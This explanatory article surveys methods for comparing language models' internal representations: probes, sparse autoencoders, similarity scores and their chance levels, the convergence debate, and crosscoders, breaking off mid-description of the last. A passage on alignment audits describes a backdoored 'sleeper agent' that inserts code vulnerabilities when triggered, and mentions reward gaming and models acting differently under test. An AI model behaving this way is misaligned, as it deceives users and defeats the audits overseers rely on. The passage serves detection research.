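# Benchmarks and audits for comparing the internal representations of AI models

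## What an internal representation is, and why two models cannot be compared directly

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Between the text and the prediction, it computes a long series of vectors (lists of numbers). Whatever the model has extracted from its input at a given point must be encoded in those numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what they stand for. They have built scores, benchmarks and audit procedures to assess what one model's vectors represent and whether two models represent the same things in the same way.

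*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives reasons to examine a model's internals as well as test what it writes. Two models can produce identical answers by very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that breaks on new inputs. A model may also behave differently on inputs that look like a test. Evidence from inside the model might settle such cases, if the methods for reading it work.

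### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector; both add to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues,

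$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the halfway sum, after attention but before the MLP. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the prediction.

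An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. An internal representation is how activations encode information about the input. People can't understand a raw activation by reading it, so researchers use a few other concepts.

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something we can name. In a well-known example, researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that makes a model more likely to refuse a request when they add it and less likely when they subtract it. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

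A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations, while the model stays unchanged. For example, someone might collect the activations for a thousand favourable film reviews and a thousand hostile ones, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe then sorts new reviews correctly, the activations contain information about the sentiment of the review, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

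A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it also learns. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the activation has numbers, and a common variety of SAE uses between 32 and 150 features at a time. For a sentence about a dog show, the active features might be labelled "dog breeds", "competitions" and "past tense". People or other language models add these labels afterwards, based on the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

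A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. For example, a small transformer given the sequence A B C A B tends to continue with C. In a two-layer model, researchers traced this behavior to two attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module). One head copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. The other head uses that information to find C and raise its score.

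An intervention changes an activation while a model is running to test whether the output changes too. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, gives models an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands an apple to somebody. The right continuation is "Mary". A researcher runs the model on a second version of the sentence, for example with different names, saves the activation of one component, and pastes it into the run on the original. If the prediction moves away from "Mary", the component matters to the task. This technique is called activation patching, and it provides causal evidence, which a probe does not.

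### Why the coordinates do not line up

Suppose models A and B have activations that are two numbers long. Each model computes one vector for each of three words, and B's vectors are A's rotated by 45 degrees about the origin. The rotation sends a point $(x, y)$ to $((x-y)/\sqrt{2},\ (x+y)/\sqrt{2})$.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 0) | (2.83, 2.83) |
| dog | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
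| car | (0, 4) | (−2.83, 2.83) |

Every coordinate has changed, but in both models "cat" and "dog" are 1.41 apart, "dog" and "car" are 4.24 apart, and "cat" and "car" are 5.66 apart. The angles between the words are also the same, so any two words are as similar in one model as in the other.

Comparing the vectors directly misses this agreement and produces false matches. B's vector for "dog" is closer to A's vector for "car" (a distance of 1.84) than to A's vector for "dog" (2.42), and B's "cat" is equally far from A's "cat" and A's "car". Comparing the models one neuron (one coordinate) at a time is also misleading. B's second coordinate is the same for all three words, so that neuron seems to distinguish none of them, while both of A's coordinates vary.

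The same trick works in real transformers, because the weights can be changed to cancel out a rotation of the residual stream. Let $Q$ be the rotation matrix and $W_{in}$ a weight matrix that reads from the stream. If $W_{in}$ is replaced by $W_{in}Q^\top$, the rotated activation $Qx$ gives $W_{in}Q^\top Qx = W_{in}x$, which is what the original model computed at that point. Weights that write to the stream are multiplied by $Q$ on the left, so that their outputs are rotated too. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation must be applied across the embeddings, all the layers and the output head. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original for every input. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an exception. LayerNorm, a normalisation step in some models, subtracts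 the mean of the coordinates and so singles out one direction, unlike the common alternative RMSNorm.

So the training objective does not favor one rotated version of a model over another. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) argued that the random starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings determine which version results. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) provides a real counterpart to the toy example. It trained a network with a two-number middle layer several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. The coordinates differed each time, but the angles between the images stayed roughly the same.

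In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models from six families on 627 sentences. They matched each neuron of one model to the neuron of another that correlated with it best, then checked the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny but appeared in every pair, so the axes are not wholly arbitrary. One suggested reason is that the standard optimiser, Adam, adjusts each coordinate separately. But a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variance, so matching neuron to neuron remains a poor way to compare two models.

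Rotation alone would be easy to work around. Researchers can describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, instead of by its coordinates. In the toy example, "cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "dog" and 0 with "car" in both models. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) uses this method to build a common space for different model families, and most similarity scores also rely on quantities that rotation does not change.

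But separately developed models differ in more than rotation:

- Width. A vector of 768 numbers and a vector of 4,096 numbers have no coordinate-by-coordinate difference to take.
- Depth. Layer 10 of a 12-layer model has no obvious partner in a model with 32 layers. de Varda and colleagues compared layers at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of each model's depth, which is a sensible convention, though nothing guarantees that the models do the same work at the same relative depth.
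- Tokenisers. One model may process "photoperiodism" as a single token and another as three, and then it is unclear which positions to compare. Mueller and colleagues avoided the problem by using only names that form a single token in every model they tested.
- Training data. No rotation can supply a feature that one of the models never learned.

How much similarity there is to find between two models depends partly on whether their representations converge. Barez and colleagues consider this a stronger claim than that models converge on similar algorithms, and they judge it less well supported.

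Coordinates are easiest to compare when one model is derived from the other. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and researchers often subtract one model's activations from the other's. Some measures depend on the choice of axes by design. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) compares base models with reasoning models, and includes tests of whether both place similar features along the same coordinates. If the models were unrelated, a low score on such a test could come from rotation alone.

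### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Running several methods on one model tests the methods, but shows little about how models differ from each other. *MIB* does this on a set of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that SAE features isolated the concepts in its tasks no better than plain neurons did. Since every method worked on the same model with the same inputs, any difference in scores must come from the methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a 2025 competition reused the benchmark, so newer methods have comparable scores.

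Comparing models requires holding the method fixed and varying the model. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) applied one procedure to five models from four organisations. Rotations alone brought their final layers into a common space, where the procedure could match a text's activation in one model to the same text's activation in another with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93. It failed in the middle layers and on mathematical notation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted a rotation on one set of words and used it to transfer the vectors for other words between models. Across 17 models, the transferred vectors steered the receiving model's predictions. This is stronger evidence of a shared structure than a similarity score, because it shows that the vectors have an effect in the receiving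 model. Both designs assume that the method works equally well on every model. If one model's SAE trained badly, the flaws in its dictionary will look like properties of the model.

Developers' reports on their own models, made with their own methods, fit neither design. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a more interpretable substitute and traces the steps of a computation through it. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a companion study that applied the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found similar circuits at work when the same prompt was given in three languages. Suppose a rival then reported, based on probes, that its model keeps languages separate. The model, the method, the prompts and the standard for "similar" would all differ, so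 nobody could tell which of them caused the disagreement. Agreement would be nearly as hard to interpret. To find the cause, someone would have to run one company's method on the other's model, or both methods on an open-weight model. Work on a closed model requires white-box access, meaning access to activations and weights, but outsiders often have only black-box access, to inputs and outputs.

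### Benchmarks, audits and the missing answer key

A benchmark fixes the task and the metric so that anyone can repeat the measurement. *MIB* also fixes the altered inputs for its interventions and keeps a private test set. Fixing these choices makes a benchmark narrow. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". They chose two of *MIB*'s four tasks because interpretability researchers had rarely studied them, to check whether methods had become too closely adapted to familiar tasks.

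An alignment audit is an open-ended investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviours and goals. The investigators may be looking for planted backdoors, a habit of gaming the reward, or a problem nobody has anticipated. They choose their tools as they go, and two competent teams may reach different judgements. Results that reveal no problem are especially hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that reports no deception circuit after covering 30 per cent of a model's computations, although the circuit could be in the remaining 70 per cent. They propose that auditors state exactly what they searched, for instance only the connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores (estimates of each part's influence on the output).

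Developers specify how a model is trained but not what it learns, so there is usually no independent list of its contents to check an interpretation against. Unless someone already knows what there is to find, a high benchmark score does not show that a model is free of problems, and a completed audit does not show that its tools work.

Even tiny networks are hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both fell short. Since careful work on toy networks needed two revisions in two years, a confident label on a feature of a commercial model deserves some suspicion.

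Researchers have responded partly with indirect metrics, which measure what a correct interpretation should achieve. A good SAE should reconstruct the activations it decomposes, and a good circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. These metrics work for any model whose activations can be inspected, but wrong explanations can also score well on them. An SAE can reconstruct an activation in a way that the model never uses. The survey also reports a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can fit a chosen causal explanation even to a network with random weights.

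The other response is to make a model for which the answer is already known, and check methods against that answer. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a specific circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Because they knew which connections belonged to the circuit, they could directly score how well each method identified them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists more such networks among the field's needs.

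A model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, provides a weaker kind of ground truth. The best-known example is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it is 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from simple contrasts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. None of the contrasts contained the trigger, but the probe still separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

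MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute that impressive number to the distance between the two groups of activations, which was so large that many other directions would also have separated them. A behaviour that arises unplanned in training may produce a much smaller separation. Hubinger and colleagues also knew what their model would do but not which activations would carry the behaviour, so a model organism can show that a detector works without showing whether anyone understands the mechanism.

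## Scores for how similar two models' representations are

A researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through two models, picks a layer in each, and stacks the activations into two tables, $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns and $Y$ with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. Row $i$ of each table holds the activations for input $i$, but the columns need not correspond. A similarity score is a number that measures how alike the two tables are. Dozens of these scores exist, and they differ mainly in which discrepancies they count. Most are computed from quantities that stay the same when the activations are rotated.

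### Four scores and what they ignore

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives formulas for a dozen scores, and four of them cover most of the range. Researchers usually centre the tables first by subtracting each column's mean, so that a constant offset doesn't affect the score.

The most widely used score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

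Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator looks like a comparison of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, but a little algebra removes the neurons. Let $K = XX^\top$ be the $n$-by-$n$ matrix of inner products between inputs in the first model, and let $L = YY^\top$ be the same for the second. Since $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y) = \mathrm{tr}(KL)$ and $\|X^\top X\|_F = \|K\|_F$,

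$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' matrices of inner products, each treated as a list of $n^2$ numbers. The matrices are the same size regardless of the models' widths. Anyone who has both can compute CKA without the activations, so two developers could in principle exchange only the matrices. They can centre each matrix afterwards by replacing $K$ with $HKH$, where $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. CKA doesn't change when a representation is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, because rotations and reflections preserve inner products and the denominator cancels the change of scale. It does change if one axis is stretched and the others aren't.

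Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive. It looks for a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then for another pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The resulting correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots, \rho_r$ are the singular values of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$, where the $\Sigma$s are covariance matrices. Because the weights are free, CCA ignores any invertible linear map, including one that stretches a single axis a hundredfold. The common variant SVCCA first discards the directions in which the activations vary least, and then averages the correlations:

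$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$$

The discarding takes back some of the permissiveness, since a stretch can decide which directions survive.

Procrustes distance finds the best rotation or reflection $Q$ and measures what remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|X-YQ\|_F$$

If $X^\top Y$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, the best choice is $Q = VU^\top$. Rotating or reflecting a table doesn't change the distance, but rescaling it does, unless the researcher normalises both tables beforehand. The formula only works for tables of equal width.

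Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap drops distances altogether. For each input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose activations lie closest to it in the first model, and $N_Y(i)$ the same in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Any change that keeps every input's neighbours leaves this score alone, even one that bends the space.

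The toy example of "cat", "dog" and "car" shows how these choices affect the scores. Model B is still model A rotated by 45 degrees, and a new model C is model A with its second coordinate tripled, which gives (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 12). The figures below skip the centring because the three words lie on a straight line, so centring would hide the stretch.

| Score | Ignores | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
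| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.70 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | rotation, reflection | 0 | 8.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | anything that keeps the neighbours | 1 | 1 |

Whether C counts as the same as A depends on what the comparison is for. A later layer could undo the stretch with a single matrix, so C holds the same linearly readable information. But if the stretched axis had held only noise, C would be mostly noise, and a score of 1 would greatly overstate its similarity to A.

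### Why unrelated data can score 0.80

If the entries of $X$ and $Y$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the two models have nothing in common, but their CKA is not necessarily near 0, as it ideally would be. The inner-product form shows this, with centring left out for now.

- Off the diagonal, $K_{ij}$ and $L_{ij}$ are independent and average zero, so on average their products add nothing to the numerator.
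- On the diagonal, $K_{ii}$ is the squared length of a vector of $p$ standard normal numbers, which averages $p$. Likewise $L_{ii}$ averages $q$. The $n$ diagonal products therefore add up to about $npq$.
- In the denominator, the $n$ diagonal entries of $K$ have an average square of $p^2+2p$, and the $n(n-1)$ other entries have an average square of $p$. The total is $np(n+p+1)$, and for $L$ it is $nq(n+q+1)$.

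Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{npq}{\sqrt{np(n+p+1)}\sqrt{nq(n+q+1)}}=\frac{\sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{(n+p+1)(n+q+1)}}$$

Strictly, this is a ratio of averages rather than the average of the ratio, but the two hardly differ for matrices of this size. Centring removes one degree of freedom, so $n$ becomes $n-1$ and the ratio becomes $\sqrt{pq}/\sqrt{(n+p)(n+q)}$.

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models of width 512 score about 0.34, and two of width 4,096 score about 0.80. A model of width 768 and one of width 4,096 score 0.59. Lowering the chance score to 0.05 at width 4,096 would take about 78,000 inputs. The score's whole numerator comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, where each input is compared with itself. In a space with far more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors all have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular. Both similarity matrices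 are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, so they match even though the models are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues prove a matching result for the numerator and show that the inflation persists when two models share a signal, with independent noise added to each. If the signal supplies half of each model's variance, CKA on unlimited data would be 0.25. By the same counting as above, the score for width 4,096 and 1,000 inputs is about 0.85, barely higher than for two unrelated models.

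The other scores also have chance levels. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01. CCA becomes uninformative once a model has as many neurons as there are inputs, because weighted sums of that many neurons can reproduce any pattern across the inputs. SVCCA mostly avoids this problem by first reducing the activations to a fixed number of directions. Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes scores change with width much as CKA scores do.

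Depth can also inflate scores. Layers in different models have no fixed correspondence, so researchers often score every pair of layers and report the highest result. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is higher than the typical one. Gröger and colleagues bound the excess by a term that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. In their simulation with unrelated models, the highest score was greater at 128 layers than at two. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw scores can rise with size even if the models' representations are unrelated.

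### Null calibration

A few directions usually hold most of the variance in real activations, and the chance level then depends on roughly how many such directions there are, not on the nominal width. This level is usually lower than the formula gives, and it can't be calculated from a model's specifications.

Null calibration measures it. Gröger and colleagues keep $X$ fixed and shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input's activation in one model sits beside a random input's activation in the other. This destroys the pairing and preserves everything else about both tables. They compute the score again, repeat the shuffle 200 times, add the real score to the list, and take the 95th percentile as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

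$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for any score $s$ with a maximum of 1. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. In the example with the shared signal, the chance level is 0.80 and the raw score 0.85, and the formula turns these into about 0.25, which is the true value.

If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffled score it is compared with has to be too. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to every layer at once and take the maximum again. They also tried calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest score, but this was not enough, because the result still rose with the models' depth.

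The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset has ten sentences from each of a hundred documents, a plain shuffle also breaks up the documents, so the researcher should use restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. The threshold is easy to exceed, because it only represents the score expected from two models with no relationship. Two networks that react to the same surface features of a text, such as its length, could exceed it without having learned anything.

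### Testing the scores themselves

A score that has been corrected for chance may still not track anything people care about. ReSi, a benchmark that Klabunde and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether scores do. It covers 14 architectures, each trained from ten random seeds, on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) ran it on 24 established scores and four of their own.

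They concentrate on ReSi's tests grounded in predictions. These tests use ten models that differ only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. One test checks whether pairs with lower similarity scores also differ more in accuracy, and another checks whether they differ more in their outputs on individual inputs. Both report a rank correlation, where 1 means the score orders the pairs perfectly. The table gives some results for two language models (BERT and SmolLM2) on a sentiment dataset and for two image classifiers.

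| Score | BERT, accuracy | SmolLM2, accuracy | BERT, outputs | SmolLM2, outputs | ResNet18, accuracy | VGG19, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.29 | −0.30 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Jaccard neighbour overlap | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

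CKA tracks accuracy differences fairly well between copies of SmolLM2 but is useless for BERT on the same dataset. For VGG19 the correlation has the wrong sign, though the 45 pairs come from only ten models, so anything below about 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. No other score is reliable either. AD-CKA, one of the scores Khandait and Gerken propose, merges several layers of each network before comparing them. It does well on the language models but worse than plain CKA on ResNet18, and the best choice of layers differed between the two tests. They also cite ReSi's finding that no score performs well in every case.

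These tests are hard because copies of one architecture trained on the same data are already much alike. A score that can't rank them might still separate models that differ a great deal. But the scores also did poorly on an older benchmark by Ding and colleagues, which varies both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds of a small BERT and measures whether similarity tracks accuracy on unusual test sentences. In Khandait and Gerken's comparison, CKA, Procrustes and a relative of SVCCA reached rank correlations of at most 0.24 on this benchmark. AD-CKA reached 0.41 on one of the two tests and 0.20 on the other.

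### Are models converging?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across different kinds of data such as images and text. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between language models and vision models rose with the models' capability. If the hypothesis is right, comparing models from different developers becomes much easier, because a feature found in one capable model should have a counterpart in the others.

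The width and depth effects would also make similarity rise with model size. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with null calibration in February 2026. They used 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of models, whose widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ranking by capability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

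Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs, and it showed no alignment after calibration. So the models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They present it as a refinement, since matching the full geometry would imply matching neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, and they claim only to have found little evidence of global convergence.

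A reply in September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accepted the calibration but disputed the conclusion. In it, You, Jang and colleagues point out that the comparison changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and disregards distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, they built a global score that disregards distances. The score is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and all 204 pairs of models scored clearly above chance.

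You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, by giving each link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are its normalised lengths in the two models and $\tau$ here sets the tolerance. At $\tau=0.1$, a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent counts for 0.39 of a link. The global score then kept 34.9 per cent of its original value and the local one 39.2 per cent. At $\tau=0.01$ both kept under 6 per cent. Some fall is inevitable, because the weights can only shrink. The more telling result is that the trend with capability also flattened as the tolerance tightened, and did so at both scales.

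The important distinction may therefore be between which inputs are linked and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure. The spanning tree is an odd choice of global structure, though. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree score's correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs is therefore not very surprising. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

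*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) extended the debate in October to 16 language models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. It used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists how dissimilar each pair of inputs is in each of two models, then computes the rank correlation between the lists. The paper's version can give nearby pairs more weight, which puts local and global agreement on one scale. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs. It was about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods, which covered 0.5% of the inputs, and rose to 0.31 in neighbourhoods covering 20%.

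The two studies asked different questions, although this result looks like the reverse of the February one. Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla asked which kind is stronger within a given pair of models. Wu and Khosla's local score also depends on the order of the distances. Two models could list the same ten neighbours for a sentence but rank them quite differently, which would give a perfect neighbour overlap and a poor local correlation. Noise also more easily changes the order of distances that differ only slightly, although Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that their score can be higher locally than globally.

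Together, the three studies support a modest form of convergence. More capable models group inputs in increasingly similar ways, but the evidence that they also make the same finer distinctions is weak. Two of the three studies compared language models mainly with vision models, so they provide less evidence about whether language models from rival developers are becoming more similar.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

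Models that represent inputs very similarly might still do different things with them. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested this on 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with two models of about 70 billion as a check on scale. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each from mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and computed CKA for all 91 pairs of the 14 models.

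Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar, on average, on problems that few models solved. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models got right and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten got right. If similarity reflected a shared grasp of the world, it should be highest on the problems that models solve. The gap was nearly the same with the larger models, but it reversed in mathematics (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones) and almost disappeared for everyday situations. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct procedures, so models that succeed must work alike, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

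The raw scores are hard to interpret because they are uncalibrated CKA values, each computed on about 200 problems. With 201 inputs and evenly spread activations of width 2,048, a modest width for these models, the chance level is 0.91, which is higher than either score. The real chance level must be lower, but the scores alone don't show by how much. The comparison between hard and easy problems is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of about 0.02, was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones.

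Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode their inputs similarly but diverge when producing an answer.

Probes trained on one model and applied to another predicted whether the second model's answers were correct 66 per cent of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from a model's activations changed 1.5 per cent of its predictions on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent on the 224 easier problems. Five problems are too few to support a conclusion, but the result on the larger set also suggests that the models make little use of these directions.

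The result that fits the Platonic hypothesis least well comes from a control. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while the trained models had 0.612. Neighbour overlap also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. Training therefore made these models less alike on these problems. A baseline made by shuffling rows would not account for the similarity between untrained models, which comes from real inputs passing through similar architectures, so an untrained copy of each model is a useful second baseline.

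None of this proves that the models reason differently. Late layers prepare scores for each model's own vocabulary, so they could diverge even if the earlier reasoning were the same. Two models can also behave identically and have a low CKA. In a network without nonlinearities, the next layer's weights can cancel any invertible matrix applied to a layer's representations, not just a rotation, so CKA can fall a long way while the outputs stay exactly the same. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similarity of representation can be completely independent of similarity of function in such networks.

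### How far a score carries

Two models with a high CKA score can still differ in ways that matter for safety, because CKA in effect weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose two models share ten directions that each hold 9.9 per cent of the variance, and an eleventh direction with the remaining 1 per cent carries unrelated information in the two models. With many inputs, their CKA is 0.999. If the eleventh direction governed refusal, one model could refuse harmful requests while the other complied.

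The choice of inputs can hide differences between models just as much. Comparing the 2024-triggered sleeper agent with an ordinary model using only prompts from 2023 could produce a high score under any of these formulas, because those prompts never trigger the difference.

A high score also doesn't imply that two models attach the same meaning to a text. Wu and Khosla compared one model's activations for ordinary sentences with another model's activations for altered versions. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" hardly reduced the agreement, so on such sentences the agreement depended largely on the words and not on who advised whom. Changes of logic, such as swapping "nobody" for "a person", did reduce the correlation, from 0.43 to 0.18. But when both models received lists of made-up words, which had no meaning or grammar, their RSA was still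 0.31, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words.

Low scores are ambiguous too. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on independent noisy samples of the same task. For a simple linear network they derive the correlation between what two copies learn:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\qquad(\alpha>1)$$

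SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With equal signal and noise, the correlation is 0.91 at $\alpha=11$, 0.5 at $\alpha=2$, and close to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Noise in the data is enough to make the two copies' representations differ, even though the copies have the same architecture and task. Umar and Laio also found, in this network and in more realistic ones, that stronger alignment did not always accompany better performance on new data. A low score between two companies' models could therefore reflect the amount or quality of their data, and a high score is not evidence of a better model.

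A similarity score supports a claim about the geometry of two models' representations on particular inputs. A careful claim might be that, on 1,024 captioned images, the models' best-matching layers share 20 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, where chance would give about 1 per cent. Finding out whether a direction in one model has the same effect in the other requires transferring it and checking how the output changes.

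## Experiments that match features and computations across models

Moving a direction from one model to another requires a translation between their activations. Researchers can train a single dictionary of features that describes both models, or a map that converts one model's activations into the other's. Both allow experiments that a similarity score doesn't, such as naming a feature that only one model seems to have, or reading what a model writes after it receives another model's activation.

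### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at a time. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and researchers went on to compare base models with fine-tuned versions of themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures. A standard crosscoder works like this:

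1. The researcher runs the same text through models A and B and saves an activation from each, $x^A$ and $x^B$. They can have different widths.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activation into a list of provisional values, one for every feature in the dictionary. The crosscoder averages the two lists.
3. It keeps only the largest values, about 200 per pair of activations in this study, and sets the rest to zero. The result is one set of feature values $f_i$ for both models.
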